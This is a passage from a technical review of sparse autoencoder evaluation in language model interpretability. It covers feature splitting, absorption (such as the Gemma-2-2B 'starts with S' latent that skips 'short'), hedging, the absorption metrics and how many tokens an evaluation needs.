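Adding three of these vectors to the overall average approximates any activation, and swapping one vector for another changes one attribute. More than 80% of the time, the model's prediction after a swap matched its prediction with activations from a prompt that really had the new value. But for the subject's name, making no change often did nearly as well, so that part of the test provides little evidence.

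They then trained SAEs on activations from the same task and examined one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The names can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs used ten or more latents to represent the order. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared the same name order but no other apparent meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. Similar latents appeared with different random seeds and different training data more often than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

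These latents fit neither reading well, because they are not recognisable finer concepts or obvious combinations of known ones. Makelov and colleagues caution that the SAE may not have failed, because the sparsest description of the model's activations may not include a two-valued attribute. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the split latents have different causal roles.

Editing with these SAEs was also less precise. Changing up to six latents could alter the order of the names but had only a small effect on the indirect object's name. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. A split can therefore make a model harder to control even if every latent in it is accurate.

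The same attention head also had a coverage problem that Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. The head represents both names, and removing either one affects the model's answer by a similar amount. The SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for nearly all of the 216 names when they were indirect objects, but never for more than 22 when they were subjects, even in dictionaries with 8,192 latents. Both roles use the same list of names, so rarity probably doesn't explain the difference.

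The vectors for the subjects' names are slightly shorter, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that the stronger names were hiding the weaker ones. When they subtracted a growing share of the indirect object's vector from each activation, the SAEs found more of the subjects' names. They also reproduced the effect with random vectors of matching lengths, but only at high F1 thresholds, such as 0.9, whereas in GPT-2 it was clear at 0.5. Strength is therefore probably only part of the explanation. A concept missing from an SAE may still be common, important to the model and only slightly weaker than another concept in the same place.

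### When 1,000 latents beat two

Makelov and colleagues also constructed a case, which Shi and colleagues discuss in their review of superposition, where training loss can favour far more latents than the data seem to need. The data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin, so a sensible dictionary would have two latents, one pointing to each centre. For every L1 penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary. At higher weights, the best two-latent dictionary hardly fired.

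More training data wouldn't change this, because the construction doesn't depend on a particular sample. SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the clouds also used many latents. The objective can therefore favour many latents when the data contain only two categories.

But the result doesn't show that the objective gains anything from dividing a category in itself. The centres are 2 units from the origin, so they contribute 4 to the average squared length of a point, while the random scatter around them contributes 100. Much of the advantage probably comes from the scatter, because 1,000 latents can reconstruct some of it and two can reconstruct almost none. In a real model, the equivalent would be latents that fit meaningless variation within a concept, as may have happened with the order of the names.

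### Continuous features

Variation within a concept can also be meaningful without forming separate concepts, as when a model arranges the months in a circle. If only one latent can fire at a time, 12 evenly spaced latents leave an error of up to 26% of the circle's radius, and 24 leave up to 13%. Doubling the number of latents roughly halves the error, but they all still describe the same circle.

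*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* generalises this. Suppose a feature needs $d$ dimensions and the SAE allows at most $k$ latents to fire for it. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of latents needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the feature's strength and $C$ is a constant. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough, although an ordinary SAE may need twice as many latents because activations can't be negative. Even then, an L1 penalty can reward extra directions for the same reason that it rewards composites. In Mistral-7B, the paper selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months.

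Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that such splitting is common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studied how five SAE designs represent continuous concepts, or feature manifolds, such as years, colours and temperature. The SAEs needed many more latents to represent a concept than the concept had dimensions. Some latents responded to part of a range, such as a decade, while others responded to a year's last digit and so fired once every ten years. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. This supports treating the days as positions on one feature, even though a separate latent for each day would be easy to interpret.

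Michaud and colleagues worked out how much this could reduce coverage. Suppose the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

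because common features keep taking more latents. For artificial features shaped like hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 0.34, one of the paper's speculative estimates, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about six times as many features.

The problem may be much smaller in practice. When artificial features varied in strength, as real ones probably do, extra latents soon stopped helping, and the features needed only about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded latents in public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, but found few with almost identical directions. In the dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. Bhalla and colleagues show that real SAEs do divide continuous features, but they don't show that these features take up most of a dictionary.

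An evaluator can recognise this kind of split by ordering examples by value, such as year or temperature, and plotting each latent's activation. Latents with overlapping peaks probably share one continuous feature. Similarity between decoder directions is again unreliable. When Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, decoder similarity failed to sort them into the right groups. Co-activation did better, as did a statistical model of which latents make others more or less likely to fire.

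### Testing behaviour and choosing for the task

The most direct test of whether a split matters to the model is to replace one sibling latent with another. On a token where the comma latent has activation $z$, the evaluator subtracts $z\,d_{\text{comma}}$ from the model's activation, adds $z\,d_{\text{full stop}}$, and records how the next-token predictions change. If a capitalised word becomes much more likely, the model uses the distinction. Any change to an activation has some effect, so the evaluator should compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length as the difference between the two contributions. Among the ten latents that shared one attribute in GPT-2, swapping two that represent the same order of names should have little effect, while swapping two that represent opposite orders should change the answer.

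A composite latent can also pass this test. Latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics would have different effects because the directions for mathematics and physics do. The evaluator can check for this by adding separate directions for "the" and for mathematical prose, then comparing their combined effect with that of the fine latent. If the effects match, the distinction is real, but the fine latent is probably not a separate feature.

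The choice also depends on the task. A tool that finds the ends of sentences needs a latent for full stops, while one that removes punctuation must detect all punctuation. If only narrow latents are available, the evaluator can count the concept as present when any of them fires, but their false firings add up. Suppose a concept occurs on 1% of tokens. Ten latents together find every case, but each also fires wrongly on a different 0.1% of the other tokens. The group's precision is about 0.50, compared with 0.91 for one general latent that finds every case and has the same error rate as each narrow one.

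A split can be useful even if it is an artefact. For example, a latent that reliably detects "the" in mathematical prose helps someone searching for those uses of the word, even if the model represents the word and the subject separately. A split that reflects a real distinction in the model can also hinder someone who needs the general concept. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

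## Detecting absorption and telling it apart from splitting

Splitting is fairly easy to recognise, because a latent that fires only on commas clearly covers just part of punctuation. When a concept is absorbed, its general latent still looks complete, so finding the tokens where it fails to fire requires a dedicated test.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced it with artificial data containing four features. The features had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and had strength 1 whenever they were present. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of examples, and features 1, 2 and 3 each appeared in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly.

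The team then let feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, much as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. Feature 1 was still present in 5% of examples. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed perfect, but the other two changed:

| Latent | When it fires | What it adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | Feature 0 |
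| Specific | Feature 1 is present | Features 0 and 1 together |

The SAE still reconstructs every example, but it uses one firing instead of two when both features are present.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the training loss favours this arrangement. Let $g$ be the direction of the general feature, $s$ the direction of the specific one, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The general latent has encoder direction $g - \delta s$ and decoder direction $g$. The specific latent has encoder direction $s$ and decoder direction $s + \delta g$. When both features are present, the two activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

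$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is correct for every value of $\delta$. If $p_{gs}$ is the share of examples with both features and $p_g$ the share with only the general one, the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{gs}(2-\delta) + p_g.$$

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the four-feature example, it drops from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof assumes that the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer as absorption increases, which most SAE designs either forbid or penalise. With a fixed length, absorption still gives a lower sparsity loss, for the same reason that one composite latent gives a lower loss than two separate ones. Absorption doesn't depend on an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features, where each latent that doesn't fire leaves room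 for another to fire.

Absorption can also be partial. When feature 0 varied slightly in strength, its general latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific latent. With both features at strength 1, the general latent's activation was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 occurred alone. With feature 0 at 0.75, the general latent did not fire. The specific latent adds a nearly fixed amount of the general direction, so the general latent makes up any shortfall.

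Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In another experiment, feature 1 (the specific feature) occurred without feature 0 (the general one) in 5% of its cases, and the general latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present. An evaluator who looks only for cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all would miss this.

### The "starts with S" latent that skips "short"

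The clearest real example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 is the "starts with S" detector mentioned earlier, which doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

Latent 1085 hardly looks like a first-letter latent. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly. What latent $i$ adds along the probe direction $p$ is

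$$c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p),$$

where $d_i$ has length 1. If latent 6510 normally fires at 10 with a similarity of 0.6, it contributes 6. If latent 1085 fires at 50 with a similarity of 0.12, it also contributes 6.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution by prompting it for the first letter of "short". They measured its confidence as the correct letter's logit (raw score) minus the average logit of the other 25. They then ran the SAE inside the model, adding back its reconstruction error so that the SAE itself didn't change the output, and set one latent at a time to zero on "short".

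Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the measure by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When the team removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore relied on the "starts with S" part of latent 1085, not on something else about the word "short".

Such gaps would also make editing unreliable. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and turned on the latent for another letter. This edit completely changed some words but had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because turning off a latent has no effect on words where it was already off.

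### The ablation metric

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure that they could apply to every letter and to hundreds of SAEs:

1. Choose the main latents for a letter, using the F1-jump rule for counting splits.
2. Find test words that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much zeroing each active latent would reduce the model's confidence in the correct letter. The method is integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the model for each latent.
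4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 greater than that of the next latent.

The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

For example, suppose the probe is right on 1,000 words and the main latents don't activate on 300 of them. If 40 of 200 words sampled from those 300 pass step 4, an estimated 60 words are absorbed, and the absorption rate is 6%. This is much lower than the main latents' miss rate of 30% (a recall of 70%), because most of the misses have some other explanation or don't meet the strict definition of absorption.

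Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds after inspecting clear cases. Typical absorbing latents had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so they say nearly any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 would work. They also expect any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 to give similar results. They chose a conservative test because they wanted to establish that absorption exists. The test leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the general direction, and they expect it to underestimate absorption.

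The metric also stops working partway through the model. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model moves the first-letter information from the word to the position where it gives its answer. Changing the word's activation after that has little effect, so Chanin and colleagues report results only up to layer 17. Absorption may well continue in later layers, but this metric can't detect it there.

### The projection metric

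*SAEBench* replaces the ablation step with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. This works at any layer and doesn't require the model to answer a question. It can also count partial absorption and absorption by several latents.

Let $M$ be the set of main latents, $A$ the set of absorbing latents and $x$ the model's activation. A word can receive a positive score only if it meets three conditions:

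- The probe classifies it correctly.
- The main latents contribute less than the full amount present in the model's activation, so $\sum_{i \in M} c_i < x \cdot p$.
- The absorbing latents supply at least a share $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ of that amount, so $\sum_{i \in A} c_i \ge \tau_{\text{pa}}\,(x \cdot p)$.

To belong to $A$, a latent outside the main group must have a positive contribution and a cosine similarity with the probe of at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$. A further setting limits how many such latents can count. The score for the word is then

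$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \sum_{i \in M} c_i},$$

or 0 if it fails a condition. The final result is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. In this invented example, the model's activation has a projection of 10 on every word:

| Word | Main latents contribute | Other positive contributions | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
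| sand | 10.5 | 2 | 0 |
| seven | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| strong | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| short | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.425. *SAEBench* reports one minus this, 0.575, so that a higher score is better. The main latents fire on the other three words, so the ablation metric could count only "short", giving a rate of at most 0.25.

The default settings define absorbing latents very broadly. With $\tau_{\text{pa}} = 0$, $\tau_{\text{ps}} = -1$ and as many absorbing latents allowed as the dictionary contains, any active latent outside the main group counts if its direction points even slightly towards the probe. If the main latents are inactive and one unrelated latent contributes 0.1 out of 10, the score is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, which indicates complete absorption even though the dictionary has lost 99% of the concept's signal.

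Small accidental contributions can also add up. Suppose a model's activations have 2,500 dimensions and 60 unrelated latents fire at strength 10 in random directions. Their similarities with the probe will typically have a magnitude of around 0.02, and about half will be positive. The positive ones contribute about $60 \times 10 \times 0.008 = 4.8$, and the metric ignores the negative ones that would cancel them. If the main latent contributes 6, the score is about 0.44 whenever the word meets the second condition, which would happen by chance about half the time. Real decoder directions aren't random, so this example doesn't estimate the error for any actual SAE, but it is a good reason to repeat the calculation with random probe directions and to report results with a higher $\tau_{\text{pa}}$.

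Measured absorption depends on the definition used. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports average absorption of 66.1% on the first-letter task for a standard SAE on Mistral-7B. Only 17.0% of cases met a stricter definition, in which all the main latents fall below an activation threshold and another latent explains a substantial part of the letter's representation. Some of the gap may be real partial absorption, and some may come from small, unrelated contributions.

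It is also unclear how much these scores vary when the test is repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other measures in *SAEBench* but left out the absorption score because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than overall quality.

### How absorption changes with L0 and width

Absorption is higher on both metrics when L0 is lower and when the dictionary is wider. This fits the mechanism, since a tighter limit on firings increases the benefit of saving each one, and a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can take over from a general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They saw no obvious pattern across layers, but rates varied widely between letters. In *SAEBench*, absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly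 in Matryoshka SAEs.

In a later replication, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák (2026) measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trend by looking only at which latents fire. They called a latent a child of a letter if at least half of the training tokens on which it fired started with that letter. A token counted as absorbed if a child latent fired and no main latent did. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, this happened on 35% of a letter's tokens at an L0 of 40. When L0 rose to 160, the probability that a main latent fired alongside a child rose from 0.41 to 0.91. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't require the child latent to supply any of the letter's direction,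 so it can count ordinary misses as absorption.

Raising L0 is only a partial remedy, because it also makes the main latents fire on more words that start with other letters. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, single latents had the highest average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and for rare ones such as Z it was the lowest tested.

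### From vocabulary lists to running text

Both metrics were developed on spelling tasks with single words, not on running text. Chanin and colleagues place single words in a short spelling prompt, and *SAEBench* takes the same kind of words from the model's vocabulary. In 2026, *Tree SAE* still used the first-letter task to measure both absorption and splitting.

The absorption rate computed over a vocabulary can be very different from the rate in a document. Suppose a latent for words starting with S does not fire on 20 of 1,000 vocabulary items because of absorption, a rate of 2%. If those 20 include "she", "said" and "so", they might make up 30% of the S words in a novel. This is a realistic concern because common words are the most likely to have latents of their own, and those latents can absorb the general direction. An evaluator who plans to use a latent on documents should measure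 absorption on documents and report it both per token and per distinct word.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* is the closest published test of meanings in ordinary text. It examined ten families of words, such as months and animals, where they occurred in the Pile. Average absorption was between 46% and 55% in three kinds of standard SAE trained on GPT-2. The result for TopK SAEs was particularly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs.

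These figures suggest that absorption isn't limited to spelling, but they probably include some cases of splitting. In an SAE for a different model, Mistral-7B, the same study found many latents that respond to month names. If a dictionary has a latent for each month but none for months in general, the F1-jump rule may select a few of the single-month latents as the main ones. The projection metric would then treat the rest as absorbing, even though there is no general latent to absorb from.

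Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose measures that need no labels once the evaluator has matched general parent latents to specific children. One is the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires:

$$s_{\text{ai}} = P(z_{\text{parent}} > 0 \mid z_{\text{child}} > 0).$$

A low $s_{\text{ai}}$ points to complete absorption. To find partial absorption, Grandien and colleagues check how often the parent's activation is at least as high as the child's when both fire. They also measure whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child. In the artificial example with imperfect co-occurrence, the parent fired whenever both features were present, so $s_{\text{ai}}$ would be about 0.95, too high to suggest absorption. But the parent fired at only 0.67 and the child at 1.05, so comparing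 their activations would reveal the partial absorption. Grandien and colleagues found both kinds of absorption, but they tested SAEs on images, so the result is only indirect evidence about text.

An evaluator could build a test for running text from these methods. For a concept such as "animal", the steps would be:

1. Label the animal words in a set of documents, and keep the tokens on which a probe detects the concept but the general latent is silent.
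2. Calculate each active latent's contribution $c_i$ along the probe direction.
3. Count absorption only if one latent, or a small group, supplies a substantial share of $x \cdot p$, such as half.
4. Repeat the calculation with random directions in place of the probe.
5. Check a sample of the absorbed tokens by zeroing the absorbing latents and measuring a behaviour that depends on the concept.

The last step is the hardest, because ordinary text rarely comes with a question whose answer depends on a word being an animal.

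### When the two metrics disagree

Dvořák tested both metrics on whether a word is capitalised. His version of the projection test was stricter than the *SAEBench* default because it counted only cases with a single dominant latent outside the main group.

| Metric | Capitalisation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.12 of 130 tokens (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19) | 0.03 for random directions (0.01 to 0.08); 0.53 for spelling |
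| Ablation, Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 727 tokens | |
| Ablation, Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0.045 for spelling at the same layer and L0 |

The zeros don't seem to come from the model failing at the task, since Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on capitalisation was 0.91. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder to bring accuracy down to about 0.9 as well, the ablation metric still detected absorption on roughly 2% to 3.5% of spelling tokens. He concludes that the projection metric overestimates absorption for capitalisation, which the SAE may spread over several latents.

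The two metrics do disagree, but this doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The ablation metric counts a word only if one latent has a much larger effect than any other. If three latents together replaced the main one, the metric could be zero even though the main latent had a serious gap. The projection result is only slightly above the random baseline, and the two intervals just overlap.

This is a small study by one person on one model family and one kind of SAE. Dvořák notes that capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data, as the others had 9 to 33 tokens. He also hasn't shown a case where relying on the projection metric leads to a practical mistake.

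He also found that as accuracy on the first-letter task rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed at around 0.60. A model that is bad at the task can therefore appear to have little absorption under the ablation metric, so it makes sense to compare ablation rates only between models with similar accuracy.

### Separating absorption from splitting

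*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives a formal model that distinguishes absorption from splitting by the directions of the latents. In a clean split, every child has the same direction as its parent. An absorbing latent points along $s + c\,g$, where $s$ and $g$ are the specific and general directions and $c$ is the relative strength of the general one. If $s$ and $g$ are perpendicular, the similarity of 0.12 for latent 1085 corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.12.

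The model also suggests a measure of how much of the general feature has moved to other latents:

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{gen}}^2\,\mathbf{1}_S\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{gen}}^2\big]}.$$

Here $h_{\text{gen}}$ is the activation the general latent would have without absorption, and $S$ is the set of absorbed cases. In the four-feature example, $\varphi$ is $0.05/0.25$, or 20%.

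Directions are less helpful in real dictionaries, because the children in a split can have combined directions too. The comma, full-stop and question-mark latents in the split punctuation dictionary each combine the punctuation direction with one of their own. It is more useful to compare recall on each subtype:

| Dictionary | Latent | Commas | Full stops | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
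| Split | Comma latent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | Full-stop latent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Split | Question-mark latent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Punctuation latent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | Question-mark latent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, one latent covers most subtypes and misses a few, while no single latent in the split dictionary covers most of them. The difference is a matter of degree when a concept has only three subtypes, but it is much clearer when a concept has hundreds, such as words starting with S.

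Both absorption metrics can fail to distinguish absorption from splitting when a subtype is rare. By the earlier calculation, a subtype must cover about 5.8% of a concept before its latent raises F1 enough to join the main group. If a split dictionary also had a semicolon latent covering 3% of punctuation, the F1-jump rule would leave it out, and an evaluator could mistake it for an absorbing latent. It is therefore worth checking that at least one main latent is general before reporting absorption.

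*HiPACE* (2026) makes a related distinction between a dictionary that has no latent aligned with the general concept and one whose latent doesn't fire on some of the concept's members. It classifies the metric from *A is for Absorption* as a test for the second problem. A new SAE design that is claimed to reduce absorption may therefore reduce only one of these problems.

### Hedging

Absorption requires the SAE to have latents for both the general and the specific feature. Hedging occurs when the SAE has only one latent available for the two features, and that latent mixes them because doing so lowers reconstruction error.

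Suppose a general feature $g$ is present, and a specific feature $s$ accompanies it 20% of the time. Both have length 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If a single latent with direction $g$ fires at strength 1, it misses $s$ completely, and the average squared error is 0.20. Changing its direction to $g + 0.2s$ lowers the error to 0.16, even though the latent now adds a little of $s$ when $s$ is absent. In the one-latent SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained for *Feature Hedging*, the share of $s$ was about a quarter, slightly more than in this calculation, because the latent could also fire more strongly when $s$ was present.

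Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative component of the other. When they were positively correlated but could also occur separately, hedging appeared with a weak L1 penalty and disappeared with a stronger one. A stronger penalty didn't remove hedging in the hierarchical or negatively correlated cases, because blending the features there didn't make the latent fire more often.

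Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder helps distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging adds the same kind of mixture of other features to both. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction clean but adds a negative amount of the specific feature to its encoder, which stops the latent from firing when that feature is present. Because the signs are opposite, the two problems can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues balanced them almost perfectly in an artificial example by adjusting how much weight a Matryoshka SAE gave to its smaller inner dictionary, though they don't expect a single setting to work for every latent in a real model.

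To measure hedging in a real SAE, they add $N$ new latents and continue training. They also continue training an unchanged copy on the same tokens. If an old latent had been carrying part of a new latent's feature, it should now lose that part. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the decoder directions of old latent $i$ in the two SAEs. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

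where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of $\delta_i$ within the space covered by the new latents' directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for $N$ random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would predict. Absorption shouldn't produce this result, because it changes the old latent's encoder and not its decoder.

In one test, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS and other files. Hedging should occur in pairs like this, where one feature is more general than the other. Width affected the hedging degree much more than L0 did, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low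 L0 had somewhat more hedging.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required. The published tests added 64 latents and trained each version on another 250 million tokens. The result is also an average over the whole dictionary, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the latent for a particular concept is affected. Comparing a single latent's encoder and decoder with probe directions for both features takes much less compute, but the encoder and decoder can also differ for reasons other than absorption.

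### A diagnostic table

Together, the measurements usually show which of the four problems is present, but no single measurement separates all four. The table applies when a linear probe finds the concept in the model's original activations.

| Measurement | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the best latent on each subtype | High on one or a few, near zero on the rest | High on most, near zero on a few | Often high, but activation also depends on a correlated feature | Low on all or most |
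| F1 as a sparse probe gains latents | Rises in clear steps if the subtypes are common | Starts fairly high, then rises slowly | Rises little if no other latent separates the features | Stays low with a few latents |
| Latents that fire where the best one is silent | Latents for other subtypes | A specific latent that supplies much of the concept's direction | No consistent replacement | Latents that supply little of the concept's direction |
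| Encoder and decoder of the general latent | There is no general latent | The encoder contains a negative amount of the specific feature; the decoder is clean | Both contain part of the correlated feature | There is no general latent |
| Probe on the reconstruction | Finds the concept | Finds the concept | May find the concept but struggle to separate it from the correlated feature | Fails if the SAE has lost the information |
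| Usual effect of a wider dictionary | More and narrower latents | More absorption | Less hedging | The concept may gain a latent |

Splitting and absorption can occur together. For example, a "starts with L" concept might split into capital and lower-case latents, and the lower-case latent might fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. An evaluator should identify the split first, then test each resulting latent for absorption on its own part of the concept.

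## Setting the number of tokens

Testing each part of a concept separately leaves fewer cases for each test, so an evaluator should work out in advance how many tokens of text to collect. This number is separate from the number of tokens used to train the SAE. Collecting more evaluation text makes the results less uncertain, but it can't fix a dictionary that is worse because the SAE was trained on too few tokens.

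### How many tokens it takes to see a latent fire

Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently each time. In $N$ tokens it fires $Np$ times on average, and the probability that it never fires is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that it never fires in a sample of $N$ tokens falls to 5% when $Np$ is about 3. A 95% chance of seeing at least one firing therefore takes about $3/p$ tokens, which is 3 million tokens for a latent that fires once per million.

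Collecting 15 firings of the same latent takes much more text. A sample of 15 million tokens contains 15 firings on average but has a 47% chance of containing fewer. For a 95% chance of success, collecting at least 15 firings takes about 22 million tokens, and collecting at least 100 takes about 117 million.

The first formula also works in reverse. If a latent does not fire on any of $N$ tokens, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its firing rate is below $3/N$. If it does not fire on any of 10 million tokens, the evaluator can therefore rule out rates above 0.3 per million at that confidence level, but not a rate of 0.1 per million.

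Measuring precision requires a sample of the latent's firings, so $p$ is the latent's firing rate. Measuring recall requires a sample of the concept's occurrences, including those where the latent doesn't fire, so $p$ is the concept's frequency.

With $n$ independent cases, the standard error of a recall of $R$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

For a recall of 0.8, the standard error is 0.10 with 15 cases and 0.04 with 100. The 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.93 with 15 cases and from about 0.71 to 0.87 with 100. Fifteen cases are therefore enough to distinguish a good latent from a useless one, but not a recall of 0.8 from one of 0.7.

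Real cases are rarely independent. The name "Barnet" might appear 20 times in an article about the borough and then not at all for millions of tokens. If each document contributes $m$ cases, and results within a document have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 100 cases from 10 documents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 18, which raises the standard error from 0.04 to 0.09. Clustering also delays the first firing. If a latent's firings come in groups of 10, seeing it once takes about 30 million tokens instead of 3 million. It helps to take only one or two cases from each document, and to estimate the error by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens.

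### Published evaluation budgets

The last column of this table applies the formulas above to some published budgets, ignoring clustering.

| Measurement | Text used | Total tokens | Firing rate needed for a 95% chance of enough firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, *SAEBench* | 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens | 410,000 | 7.3 per million (one firing) |
| Sparsity, *SAEBench* | 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens | 4.1 million | 0.7 per million (one firing) |
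| Automated description, *SAEBench* | Sequences of 128 tokens | 2 million | 1.5 per million (one firing) |
| Sensitivity, Tian and colleagues | Sequences of 128 tokens | 2 million | 11 per million (15 firings) |
| Firing rates, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Not divided by latent | 15 million | 0.2 per million (one firing) |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Every token contributes to this average, so 410,000 tokens can be enough to estimate it. But the average reveals almost nothing about rare concepts. If the SAE badly reconstructed a kind of token that occurs once per million tokens, a sample of 410,000 would have a 66% chance of containing none.

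The token budgets also reflect limits on computing time. *SAEBench* aims to evaluate an SAE within one to two hours. Its full set of tests takes about 65 minutes on one GPU for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after 107 minutes of preparation that later SAEs can reuse. Budgets chosen this way are reasonable for comparing many SAEs, but anyone relying on one rare latent needs a larger sample for that latent.

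### Latents that a fixed budget leaves out

A fixed number of tokens excludes more latents from a wide dictionary than from a narrow one. The average firing rate of a latent is L0 divided by the dictionary's width. At an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in about 660 if the dictionary has 65,536 latents, but on one in about 10,500 if it has 1,048,576. Most latents fire less often than average because a few very active ones raise the average.

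Tian and colleagues used two filters, one to remove latents with too few examples and one to remove latents that often failed to fire on shortened passages. They report that these filters excluded 35% of latents on average in the smaller SAEs from *SAEBench*, 51% in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 79% in those with about 1 million.

Rarity explains only a small part of the last two figures. The evaluation started with 2,500 latents from each Gemma Scope SAE:

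| Width | Latents sampled | Left after the first step | Left after the shortened-passage test | Excluded by that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 65,000 | 2,500 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| About 1 million | 2,500 | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

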